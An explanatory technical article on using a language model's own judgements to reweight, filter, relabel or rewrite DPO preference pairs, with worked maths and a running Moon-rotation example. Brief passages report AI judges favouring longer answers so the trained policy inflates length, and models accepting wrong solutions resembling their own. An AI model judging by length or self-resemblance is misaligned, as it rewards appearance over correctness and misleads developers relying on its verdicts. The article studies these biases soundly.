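# Using a Model's Own Judgements to Refine or Filter Preference Data

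## Preference pairs, and what a model's own judgement can change in them

Developers usually train a conversational language model first to predict text, then to follow instructions, and finally to favour the kind of answer people prefer. The final stage uses comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two responses, and a label recording which response a judge preferred. Self-refinement of preference data is a group of techniques in which the model being trained assesses these comparisons. Based on its assessment, the developer may give a comparison more or less weight, discard it, swap its label, or have one of the responses rewritten.

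These techniques grew out of work on models that correct their own text. In Constitutional AI (Anthropic, 2022), a model criticises and revises its answers against a written list of principles. It also picks the better of two answers, which yields new comparisons. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as the earliest documented large-scale use of synthetic data for this kind of training. Self-Refine (2023) used a similar cycle of criticism and revision while answering, without any training. By 2024, Self-Rewarding Language Models had combined the two ideas. A model graded its own responses, trained on the results, and repeated the process.

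Our example throughout is the prompt "Why do we always see the same side of the Moon?" Response A is "The Moon turns once on its axis in the time it takes to circle the Earth, about 27 days, so the same half always faces us." Response B is "The Moon does not rotate, so the same half always faces us." A is correct, while B is a common mistake that must be wrong because a Moon that did not rotate would show us all its sides over a month. The prompt, the two responses and a label make up a preference pair. The response labelled better is the chosen response and the other is the rejected response. A careful annotator chooses A, but a hurried one may well choose B, which is shorter and sounds just as confident. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) counts length and confident wording among the superficial cues that distort labels.

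### From a label to a loss

To learn from such labels, a training method needs a rule that connects them to quality. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a numerical score $r(x,y)$, the reward, and sets the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

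The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. When one reward is higher by 2, that response has an 88% chance. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same constant to both does not change it.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older approach, fits a separate reward model to the labels and then trains the language model to earn high rewards without straying far from where it began. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the known solution to the older problem:

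$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

Here $\pi^*(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the ideal trained model gives to response $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before training. The positive constant $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The sign $\propto$ means "is proportional to". Dividing the right-hand side by a number $Z(x)$, which is the same for every response to the prompt, makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives $\beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \log Z(x)\big]$. The number $Z(x)$ is hard to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so its term cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's.

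What remains is the implicit reward. For the policy $\pi_\theta$, the language model in training with parameters $\theta$, it is

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

A response's implicit reward is positive if training has made the response more probable than it was at the start, and negative if less probable. The margin $m$ of a pair is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The DPO loss for the pair is $-\log \sigma(m)$, and training lowers the average loss over the dataset.

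Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1. The reference model gives response A a log-probability of −30 and response B one of −25. Partway through training, the policy gives them −24 and −39. A's implicit reward is then 0.1 × 6 = 0.6, and B's is 0.1 × (−14) = −1.4. If A is labelled as chosen, the margin is +2 and the loss is 0.13, but if the hurried annotator has labelled B as chosen, the margin is −2 and the loss is 2.13.

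### How strongly each pair acts on the model

The gradient of the loss, which tells the optimiser how to adjust the parameters, has a simple form:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[g_c - g_r\big],$$

where $g_c$ is the change in the parameters that would raise the log-probability of the chosen response fastest, and $g_r$ is the same for the rejected response. The bracket sets the direction, towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ sets the strength. A pair with a margin of +2 gets a weight of 0.12, and a pair with a margin of −2 gets 0.88, more than seven times as much.

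This weighting is sensible when labels are correct, because it concentrates updates on pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues also found that a naive version without the weight could make the model's output degenerate. But the weighting does harm when a label is wrong. In the example, the policy has correctly learned to favour A but the label is B, so the mislabelled pair receives the weight of 0.88. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) warn in *ROPO* that DPO can amplify the effect of noise in this way. The gradient analysis in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion: strong updates on low-margin pairs help when labels are good and plentiful, but those pairs are likely to include the mislabelled ones.

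A negative margin may occur because the label is wrong, or because the policy has not yet learned a correct label. Liang and colleagues work out how hard it is to tell these cases apart by the loss. If 30% of labels are flipped and judges prefer the better response only 60% of the time, the policy's preference probabilities must be within 4 percentage points of their final values before the DPO loss is certain to be lower on a correctly labelled pair than on a flipped one. A half-trained model's probabilities will often be further off than that.

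At the start of training, the margin carries no information because the policy and the reference model are identical. Every margin is zero and every weight is one half, as *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) derives. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) adds that a large difference in quality between two responses does not by itself change this initial weight. As training proceeds, the margin reflects what the policy has learned so far, including anything it has learned from wrong labels.

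### Why pairs differ in worth

The most obvious reason to change preference pairs is that some labels are wrong. Citing earlier studies, Liang and colleagues put the share of noisy preferences at 20% to 40%, whether people or language models did the labelling. They also show that if judges truly prefer A with probability $P$ and a share $\eta$ of labels is flipped at random, DPO converges on a preference probability of $P + (1-2P)\eta$, which is 66% for $P$ = 90% and $\eta$ = 30%. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) shows that the optimal margin under DPO is the logarithm of the corresponding odds, which in this example falls from 2.2 to about 0.7. Random noise therefore weakens the learned preference without reversing it, as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped. Systematic errors, such as a consistent bias towards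 shorter answers, do not average out, and the policy learns them as if they were preferences.

A pair may also contain two nearly equal responses. If B is a paraphrase of A, for example, the label is nearly random. The loss still falls as the margin grows, so the policy learns to favour whatever accidental features distinguish the two wordings.

In some pairs, both responses are bad. If the alternative to B were "The far side gets no sunlight", either label would promote a falsehood. Cho and colleagues call such pairs ties, along with pairs of equally good responses, and their method tries to keep ties from pushing the policy in either direction. Lambert is less pessimistic, pointing out that the chosen response is often merely better than the rejected one, and that a model can still learn from a well-labelled pair of wrong answers. The two positions are compatible if one of the bad responses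 is clearly less bad, so it is important to know how much the responses differ in quality.

The preference label leaves out the quality gap, which is how much better the chosen response really is. Annotators often did record this gap. Lambert notes that some early projects asked them to place each comparison on an eight-point scale, then reduced the answer to a binary label for training. He describes DPO as treating every pair equally in the sense that it ignores the quality gap. The weight $\sigma(-m)$ does vary from pair to pair, but only with the policy's margin.

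It is unclear how much is lost by ignoring the strength of a preference. *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025) reports an experiment with image generators in which a reward model scored the images for each prompt and the researchers formed all six possible pairs. DPO on the pairs with the widest gap in score learned faster and ended up better than DPO on all pairs, while DPO on the pairs with the narrowest gap did worst. However, Meta added a term for the strength of preference to Llama 2's reward model and removed it for Llama 3 because, according to Lambert, the improvement had diminished with scale. Neither case settles the question for DPO on text, since the first concerns images and the second a separate reward model.

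### Four things a self-judgement can do

A self-judgement is any estimate of response quality that comes from the policy itself, either as a grade it writes or as a value the developer computes from its probabilities. A self-judgement can change a preference pair in four ways.

A model's judgement can change a pair's weight. The developer multiplies the loss by a number or shifts the margin inside the logistic function. *Direct Alignment of Language Models via Quality-Aware Self-Refinement* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shifts the margin using an estimate of the quality gap. Other methods start from the model's disagreement with the annotator. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) converts the margin into an agreement score, $\tanh(m/2)$, which runs from −1 to 1. The mislabelled Moon pair would score −0.76, meaning that the model disagrees fairly confidently with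 the annotator.

A model can use its own judgement to remove a pair, which is equivalent to giving the pair a weight of zero. Liang and colleagues prove that if each weight may lie anywhere between 0 and 1 and their total is fixed, the weights that minimise the loss are all exactly 0 or 1, so the pairs with the lowest losses stay and the rest are removed. Removal can discard most of the data. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, raising the required gap in rubric scores from one point to five cut the number of selected pairs from 148,764 to 1,815.

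The model's judgement can reverse the label, which swaps the chosen and rejected responses and changes the loss to $-\log \sigma(-m)$. For the mislabelled Moon pair, a push of 0.88 towards B becomes a push of 0.12 towards A. The new push is small because the policy already favours A.

Finally, the model's judgement can lead the policy to rewrite a response. The policy might add to A an explanation of why the two periods match, or replace B with a response that makes a subtler mistake. This is the only one of the four that changes the text the policy trains on. The old label is then in doubt because the annotator never saw the new response, so the developer must either assume that the revision is an improvement or judge the pair again.

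### Fixed datasets and freshly sampled responses

In the original DPO recipe, the reference model writes two responses to each prompt, people label them, and training runs on the resulting fixed dataset. Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge that developers would rather reuse public datasets, whose responses may come from different models. Developers can instead sample new responses from the policy as it changes during training. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) distinguish three sources: offline data from a fixed dataset, off-policy data from some other model, and on-policy data from the current policy or a recent version of it.

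Fresh samples let DPO train on text the policy would actually produce. Lambert considers this important, but he also describes the rival view, called Delta Learning, that the difference between the two responses matters more than where they came from. The teams behind the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 took chosen responses from a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters and rejected ones from a Qwen 3 model with 0.6 billion.

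When a policy judges a pair from a fixed dataset, its judgement may disagree with an existing label from a person or a stronger model. A freshly sampled pair has no label, so unless another source supplies one, the policy's judgement becomes the label and there is no other label to check it against.

### Why use the model in training as the judge

The first motive for using a model's own judgements is cost. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a label from a strong language model costs less than a cent. At those rates, 60,000 pairs cost at least 60,000 dollars with human annotators and under 600 dollars with a model. But using a stronger model as judge also saves most of that money, so the case for self-judgement has to rest on other grounds. Yu and colleagues say that a strong judge such as GPT-4, or an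 ideal reward function, may not always be available. Liang and colleagues add that an outside judge may itself be misleading in specialised domains. A developer whose own model is already the strongest also has no better model to use as judge.

All of this assumes that a model can judge better than it writes. Lambert offers the intuition, without measurements, that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one, for both people and models. In their proofs, Yu and colleagues make the stronger assumption that the model can construct a reward that ranks every pair correctly, in which case the dataset would need no labels.

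How accurate the judge must be depends on whether the developer uses its verdicts to reverse labels or to remove pairs. Suppose that 80 of every 100 labels are right, that the model's verdict is right 75% of the time, and that the two err independently. They will disagree on 35 pairs, and the label will be right on 20 of those. Reversing all 35 labels raises the number of wrong ones from 20 to 25. Removing the 35 pairs instead leaves 65, of which only 5 have wrong labels. Under these assumptions, reversal helps only if the model is more accurate than the labels, whereas removal lowers the share of wrong labels whenever the model is right more than half the time, though here it also discards 20 correctly labelled pairs. These results depend heavily on the assumption of independence, which is doubtful for a policy that has already trained on the same labels. If the policy shares the hurried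 annotator's preference for short, confident answers, both will choose response B, and neither reversal nor removal will change the pair.

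## How a model scores its own responses

A developer can have a model judge its own responses by asking it for a written verdict, calculating a score from the probabilities it assigns to a response, or sampling more answers and counting how many agree. These methods differ in how much compute they use and which errors they miss, and they often give different results for the same pair of responses.

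### Grading one response at a time

A model gives a verbal score when prompted with a question, one response and a marking scheme. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used a five-point scheme. A response earns one point for relevance, another for covering a substantial part of the question, a third for answering its basic elements usefully, a fourth for being direct, comprehensive and well organised, and a fifth for expert knowledge and a close fit to the request. The model justifies its score in up to 100 words before stating it. Because scores varied between attempts, Yuan and colleagues sampled three for each response and averaged them. They had the model score four responses to every prompt, paired the highest-scoring with the lowest, and discarded the pair if the scores were equal.

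The model learned to grade with some human help. Before the first round, Yuan and colleagues trained it on 1,630 worked examples of grading, selected because their grades agreed with human rankings of the same responses.

The five criteria don't directly cover whether a response is true. Response B in the Moon example is relevant, direct and well organised, so a model that follows the scheme might give it four points, the same as A.

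Grades also bunch together. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, had models from several families grade their own answers from 1 to 10, and 10 was the most common grade for every model. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports identical scores for 67% of pairs. A tie gives the developer no label. One remedy is to use the probabilities of all the possible grades instead of only the grade that the model writes:

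$$s(x,y) = \sum_{k=0}^{5} k \, P(k \mid x, y, \text{judge prompt}).$$

If the model gives response A a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, A's score is the weighted average, 4.4. If it gives response B a 70% chance of a 4 and a 30% chance of a 3, B scores 3.7, although 4 is the most likely grade for both. *TrustJudge* (2025) uses probability-based scoring to reduce conflicts between grades and direct comparisons.

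### Comparing two responses

In a verbal comparison, the prompt contains both responses and the model picks the better one. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) uses a prompt that calls for a short explanation and a rating from 1 to 9 for each response, with instructions to disregard order and length. To save compute, the developer can skip the explanation and read the probability that the model's next word would name the first response, which takes one pass through the model and no generated text. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) chose this version in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* because their method needs a verdict at every training step.

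The number of comparisons needed to cover every pair grows quickly with the number of responses. Four responses form six pairs, so judging each pair in both orders takes twelve comparisons. Grading each response three times also takes twelve calls. With six responses, the totals are 30 comparisons and 18 gradings. A knockout tournament, which Song and colleagues tested, needs only n − 1 comparisons for n responses, but a single wrong verdict can eliminate the best response.

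Direct comparison can reveal differences that separate scores miss. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* found that GPT-5 made substantially better choices on 7,000 pairs when it compared responses directly than when it scored each from 0 to 100. But a model may also pick a winner without good grounds. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's average scores for two sets of responses differed by only 0.19 on a ten-point scale, which was not statistically significant. The model still picked winners when asked to compare the responses directly, and its choices often changed when the comparison was repeated. *TrustJudge* also documents cycles, in which a model prefers one response to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Under the Bradley-Terry model, no set of rewards can fit all three preferences.

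### Reading a score from probabilities

The plain log-probability of a response adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens, the words and word fragments that the model produces one by one:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $|y|$ is the number of tokens. The calculation takes one pass through the model. The score measures how predictable the text is, which depends on more than whether it is true or useful. A familiar misconception in common words may be more probable than a correct explanation in unusual ones. The total also favours short responses, because adding a token can't raise it. Dividing by the number of tokens removes that effect but favours responses padded with predictable phrases. Yu and colleagues use a variant that computes the probabilities after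 adding an instruction to the prompt.

The implicit reward subtracts the reference model's log-probability from the policy's, so a phrase doesn't raise the reward just because it was already likely before training. This takes a second pass, through the reference model, but DPO needs both log-probabilities anyway. A weakness of both the implicit reward and the margin built from it is that they reflect only what training has changed, including anything the policy has learned from wrong labels.

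### Counting agreement among sampled answers

A developer can also sample $k$ answers to the same prompt and score each by the share of the $k$ answers that reach the same conclusion. This is easy for a sum or a quiz question, where a program can match the final answers. An essay has no final answer to match, and for explanations like those in the Moon example, another model would have to decide which responses make the same claim. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) uses training on the majority answer as a baseline for reasoning tasks.

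Majority voting requires $k$ full answers per prompt and relies on wrong answers differing from one another. When most answers share a mistake, extra samples make that mistake look more reliable. For example, if 60% of a model's answers contain the same mistake and the rest are correct, the majority will be wrong about 79% of the time with 15 samples and about 98% of the time with 101.

### One pair, several verdicts

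Suppose that, early in training, the policy gives response A a log-probability of −27 and response B one of −24. The reference model's values are still −30 and −25, and $\beta$ is 0.1. A has 30 tokens and B has 15. The other numbers in the table are also invented, but they are plausible for a model that gives substantial probability to both the misconception and the correct answer.

| Method | Response A (correct) | Response B (wrong) | Verdict |
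|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal score out of 5 | 4 | 4 | Tie |
| Verbal comparison, A shown first | 35% | 65% | B |
| Verbal comparison, B shown first | 75% | 25% | A |
| Implicit reward | 0.3 | 0.1 | A |
| Log-probability, total | −27 | −24 | B |
| Log-probability per token | −0.9 | −1.6 | A |
| Agreement among ten new answers | 4 | 6 | B |

The implicit reward is higher for A because training has raised A's log-probability by 3 and B's by only 1, but B still has the higher total log-probability. In the verbal comparisons, the model picks whichever response comes second, and averaging the two orders gives A a 55% chance of being better. A developer who used only one of these methods would not see that they disagree.

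### When written verdicts and implicit rewards disagree

Zhou and colleagues measured this conflict. They trained Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, for three rounds using Yuan and colleagues' method. In each round, they compared the model's written grades with its implicit rewards on pairs from the previous round and on new pairs. The grades and rewards favored different responses in 48% to 52% of pairs, with no clear improvement from round to round.

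The two scores would also disagree on half the pairs if one were random and its errors were independent of the other's, however good the other was. This model's written grades were right only about 50% of the time on pairs from RewardBench, a public test of reward models. The high rate of disagreement is therefore strong evidence against the written grades of this small model, but weak evidence about its implicit rewards. When Zhou and colleagues used the implicit reward to label the data instead, the trained model did better.

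Their own method trains the two scores to agree. Let $P$ be the probability, according to the implicit rewards, that the first response is better, and let $Q$ be the probability from a verbal comparison. The method adds this term to the loss:

$$\mathbb{1}[P > \tau]\,\big(D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\|\, \bar P) + H(Q)\big) + \mathbb{1}[Q > \tau]\,\big(D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, \bar Q) + H(P)\big).$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The entropy $H$ is highest when a verdict is evenly split, so including it trains the model to give more definite verdicts. A bar marks a value that the optimiser treats as fixed. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ turns on its half of the formula when the likelier verdict has a probability above the threshold $\tau$, which Zhou and colleagues set to 0.7. Training therefore moves a score towards the other when the other is confident.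 At each step the policy also trains by DPO, but only on pairs where both scores prefer the same response.

After three rounds of the new method, Mistral-7B's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, statistically corrected for response length, rose from 10.8% to 24.9%. The benchmark has 805 instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo is also the judge. Training on written grades alone left the rate at 10.7%, training on implicit rewards raised it to 14.2%, and training on labels from a separate reward model raised it to 15.9%. For a version of Mistral-7B already trained to follow instructions, the new method raised the rate from 22.1% to 35.0%, while written grades raised it only from 23.5% to 24.0%.

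It is hard to tell how much of this gain came from consistency. The new method also used verbal comparisons where the baseline used single grades, averaged several judge prompts, and corrected for length. Zhou and colleagues removed one component at a time, but only in the third round, starting from a model that had already reached 18.5% with the full method. The final rate was 22.7% without the consistency term and 22.4% without the restriction to agreeing pairs. Both components seem to help, though each accounts for only a few points in that round.

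### Why agreement does not prove a verdict right

If two scores are each right 75% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on 62.5% of pairs, and they are right on 90% of the pairs where they agree. If both scores come from the same misconception, they may agree on every pair and still be right only 75% of the time. Scores from one model share training data and parameters, so they fall somewhere between these cases.

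Evidence suggests that different checking methods make errors that are at least partly independent. Song and colleagues found generally low correlations between the outputs of different methods in the same model. Keeping only answers that passed two checks often worked better than using either check alone. For Qwen-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, a check based on the probability of the word "Correct" raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, a written score by 2.8, and the two together by 7.7. Zhou and colleagues likewise found higher accuracy on RewardBench where written verdicts and implicit rewards agreed.

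Training two scores to agree makes their agreement weaker evidence that they are right, because the training can spread an error from one score to the other. If A is the better response, but the verbal comparison gives B an 80% chance of being better while the implicit reward gives A 55%, the consistency term pulls the implicit reward towards B. Once the implicit reward also favours B, the pair passes the agreement test and DPO trains the policy to prefer the wrong response. This was not the dominant effect in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, where the verdicts on which the two scores agreed became more accurate over the rounds for the instruction-trained model. But they needed the benchmark's external labels to measure this, and they calculated each method's accuracy only on the pairs for which it gave a usable verdict.

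### The order of presentation

Many models change their verdict when the two responses swap places. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares responses containing advertisements, eight judges gave inconsistent verdicts after a swap 31% of the time on average, and the most stable judge did so 24% of the time.

The problem is worse when the responses are similar, as they often are when one model writes both. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave judges six answers to each of 650 questions. When the answers came from six models of different ability, Gemini 2.5 Pro was inconsistent on 7% of pairs and Llama 3.1 8B on 22%. When all six came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rates were 25% and 57%. People were inconsistent on 33% of a sample of these harder pairs, but Feng and colleagues assigned the two orders to different people, so that figure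 includes ordinary disagreement.

A developer cannot correct for order by assuming that a model always favours the same position. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 908 order-dependent verdicts on a set of text summaries. It chose the second text both times in 794 of them and the first text both times in only one. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) found that the position GPT-5.4 mini favoured depended on the material. When its verdicts were inconsistent, it favoured the first text in 97% of cases for school reading passages but in only 3% for student essays.

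To check for order effects, developers usually run every comparison in both orders. They can then average the two probabilities or treat conflicting verdicts as a tie. Zhou and colleagues combined both orders with two differently worded prompts and averaged the four results. Feng and colleagues had the model write its criteria once per question and apply them to every pair, which reduced inconsistency by 16%. Grading responses one at a time avoids the effect of response order, but *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) shows that the order in which a prompt lists the possible grades also biases the result, and proposes averaging over different orders.

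Brocai and Becker argue that inconsistency matters less than these rates suggest, because it is concentrated among texts of similar quality, where a mistake does little harm. When the order of the reading passages was swapped, Gemma 3 4B gave the same verdict on just 22% of pairs and GPT-5.4 nano on 78%, yet their overall rankings matched those of teachers about equally well. This argument applies only partly to preference data, because a ranking averages many comparisons of each text, whereas a DPO dataset may contain a single pair per prompt. Still, if a developer shuffles the order, position is unrelated to content, and order bias behaves like the random label noise that weakens a preference without reversing it.

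### Length

Shuffling doesn't correct a bias toward length, because length is a property of the response itself. If a judge consistently favours longer answers, the policy learns to write them. Zhou and colleagues saw this when they trained the instruction-following version of Mistral-7B on its own written grades. Over three rounds, its average response grew from 1,549 to 2,871 in AlpacaEval's length count. Its raw win rate rose from 16% to 28%, but most of that gain came from longer answers. With the correction for length, the win rate rose from 23.5% to 26.7% in the first round and then fell back to 24.0%.

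Implicit rewards can also have a length bias, because they are sums over tokens. If training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.05 and $\beta$ is 0.1, a response of 100 tokens gains 0.5 and one of 200 tokens gains 1.0, even if the two are equally good.

A developer can look for length bias by comparing verdicts on pairs of equal or nearly equal length with verdicts on the rest. Another option is to penalize length, as Zhou and colleagues do by subtracting 0.02 from a response's score for each unit of length before converting the score into a probability. This can overcorrect. In the Moon example, the verbal comparison gave A a 55% chance after averaging over both orders. A is 15 tokens longer because it explains why the same side faces us, and a penalty of 0.02 per token lowers its chance to about 48%, which reverses a correct verdict.

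### Is judging easier than writing?

Self-judgement can improve a model only if the model can recognise better answers than it usually writes. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* explains why this might hold for reasoning. A model has to find a whole chain of valid steps to write a solution, while a checker only has to test the steps it is given.

Song and colleagues turned this premise into a measurable quantity, the generation-verification gap. If $J(f)$ is the average quality of model $f$'s answers and $f[w]$ is the distribution of its answers after filtering or reweighting by its own scores, then

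$$\text{gap}(f) = J(f[w]) - J(f).$$

The gap is the change in accuracy when a model filters its own answers, so a model that is right 40% of the time before filtering and 50% afterwards has a gap of 10 percentage points. Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. On mathematics problems, medium and large models had positive gaps when they reasoned in writing before giving a verdict. The smallest models had gaps of zero or less with nearly every checking method, although they could solve some of the problems.

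On factual questions, the gap was under one percentage point at every size tested. Qwen-2 with 72 billion parameters answered 41% of them correctly, and filtering by its own verdicts changed that by less than half a point. On small Sudoku puzzles, filtering raised the same model's accuracy from 9% to about 26%, but only the largest models benefited. This is surprising because checking a finished grid is much easier than filling one in, and it suggests that the smaller models could not carry out the check.

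*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 37 models and nine kinds of task. Checking helped most in mathematics, logic puzzles and Sudoku, and less where a checker needs the same knowledge as the writer. It also helped less with matrix multiplication, since checking the product means redoing much of the work. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checking those of unrelated models. They were also more likely to accept a wrong solution if it resembled their own, a problem related to self-preference.

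Lu and colleagues also found that training for step-by-step reasoning reduced the benefit of self-checking, even though it made models better at solving problems. They suspect that these models already check their work while writing. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of those from DeepSeek models, but in only 1% to 2% of those from two older families. Searching for phrases is a crude way to measure checking, but the result is a reason not to assume that the gains Song and colleagues found with older models will carry over to current ones. *Hard2Verify* (2025) offers some encouragement on harder mathematics. Three advanced models judged the steps of their own solutions, and their verdicts were right more often than the steps themselves. Approving every step would only have matched the share of correct steps, so the models must have rejected more wrong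 steps than correct ones.

*The Future of Facts* (2026) complicates the finding that models are no better at recognising correct facts than at producing them. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre taught eight open models invented facts and tested them throughout training. The models learned to recognise a correct answer before they could produce it, and when later trained on other material, they retained the ability to recognise answers better than the ability to produce them. The gap usually closed once a model had seen a fact often enough. GPT-5.4 showed a similar pattern on basketball games from around 2013. It gave the correct score 50% of the time, but when shown a score, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of incorrect ones.

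These figures do not directly contradict those of Song and colleagues, because Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong answers, whereas a model filtering its own samples has to reject mistakes that were plausible enough for it to generate. Davidson and colleagues also found that a model trained on a changed fact would give the new answer but accept both the old and the new one as correct. Such a model could not reliably choose between those two answers in a preference pair.

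Much preference data concerns tone, style and usefulness, where the gap is hardest to measure because there is no answer key. Davidson and colleagues point to earlier evidence that models can prefer a stronger model's writing to their own without being able to match it. Self-judgement has least to offer on tests of factual recall, which the Moon question resembles, but a model could also find the mistake in B by reasoning, without recalling the fact. That may depend on whether the judge prompt lets it reason before giving a verdict.

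## Weighting pairs by the estimated quality gap

A developer who has scored both responses in a pair can use the scores to set how strongly the pair affects the policy, without dropping, relabelling or rewriting anything. The effect is strong if response A is far better than response B, and weak if B is only a clumsier paraphrase of A. In 2024, Yu and colleagues tried to get this quality gap from the policy itself. They called their two methods Sr-DPO and Sr-IPO, where "Sr" stands for "self-refined". Both methods change only the loss and leave every response and label as it was, although the name could suggest that the model improves its answers.

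### Offsets from an outside score

The idea builds on a method that takes the gap from an outside score. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, subtract a number from the margin before computing the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(m - \Delta_r), \qquad \Delta_r = \alpha\, f\big(s(x,y_c) - s(x,y_r)\big).$$

Here $s$ is the outside score, $y_c$ and $y_r$ are the chosen and rejected responses, $f$ is an increasing function, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the offset $\Delta_r$. Setting $\alpha$ to zero gives ordinary DPO. For a pair with margin $m$, the offset changes the gradient weight from $\sigma(-m)$ to $\sigma(\Delta_r - m)$. With a margin of 2 and an offset of 1, the weight is 0.27 instead of 0.12, so training keeps widening the margin when DPO would nearly have stopped.

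The formula can also be interpreted in terms of probability. The Bradley-Terry model describes a judge who adds random noise from a particular distribution to each response's reward and picks the response with the higher total. Then $\sigma(m)$ is the probability that the chosen response has the higher total, and $\sigma(m - \Delta_r)$ is the probability that its total is higher by more than $\Delta_r$.

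Amini and colleagues mostly use the logarithm for $f$, with $\alpha = 1$. At the start of training, when every margin is zero, a score gap of $d$ then gives a weight of $d/(1+d)$. On the seven-point human scale they used for summaries, a gap of one point gives 0.5, the same as DPO, and a gap of six points gives 0.86. Classifier scores can differ by less than one, which makes the offset negative. A gap of 0.1 gives a weight of 0.09, so with such scores the method works partly by giving near-ties less weight than DPO does.

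The method did best where a classifier supplied the scores. To steer GPT-2 Large towards positive film reviews, Amini and colleagues trained it with many values of $\beta$ and looked for the runs that no other run beat on both reward and closeness to the original model. With 5,000 or 10,000 pairs, all of these runs used an offset, and with 7,500 pairs about two thirds did. When they trained GPT-Neo 2.7B to write less toxic text from 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, DPO hardly helped, while the offset almost halved toxicity. The difference between the two methods was smaller with 10,000 pairs. In both tasks, the classifier that set the offsets also measured the outcome.

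The advantage was smaller when the offsets came from human ratings of summaries. In comparisons on 100 prompts at each of five sampling temperatures, GPT-4 preferred the offset version 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of the time. With 100 prompts, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so only the 62% result is more than two standard errors from an even split.

### Taking the gap from the policy

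Many preference datasets record no such scores. Yu and colleagues therefore replace the offset with $\lambda\Delta$, where $\lambda$ is a positive constant and the refinement function $\Delta$ comes from the policy's own probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Sr-DPO}} = -\log \sigma(m - \lambda\Delta).$$

Using the margin $m$ as $\Delta$ has the same effect as changing $\beta$. The expression in brackets becomes $(1-\lambda)m$, and because $m$ is proportional to $\beta$, this is the DPO loss with $\beta$ replaced by $(1-\lambda)\beta$. Yu and colleagues reject this version as useless, although the margin is the obvious candidate because it is already the policy's estimate of how much better the chosen response is.

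Their way out is to compute the margin a second time with an instruction $p$ in front of the prompt. The instruction tells the model to generate a response with "a usefulness rating of 100 out of 100" and adds that the response should be harmless. The refinement function is

$$\Delta = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid p \oplus x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid p \oplus x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid p \oplus x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid p \oplus x)},$$

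where $\oplus$ joins the two texts. Despite the wording of the instruction, this is not a verbal score. The model writes neither a rating nor a new answer, and the developer only computes how probable the two existing responses would be if the prompt began this way. Yu and colleagues expect these probabilities to follow quality more closely than the plain ones do.

In the Moon example, the plain margin was +2 when A was the chosen response. Suppose that after the instruction the reference model gives A a log-probability of −28 and B one of −26, while the policy gives them −21 and −39. With $\beta$ at 0.1, A's implicit reward is 0.7 and B's is −1.3. All four log-probabilities and both rewards have changed, but $\Delta$ is +2, the same as the plain margin. The instruction has an effect only when it changes the two implicit rewards by different amounts.

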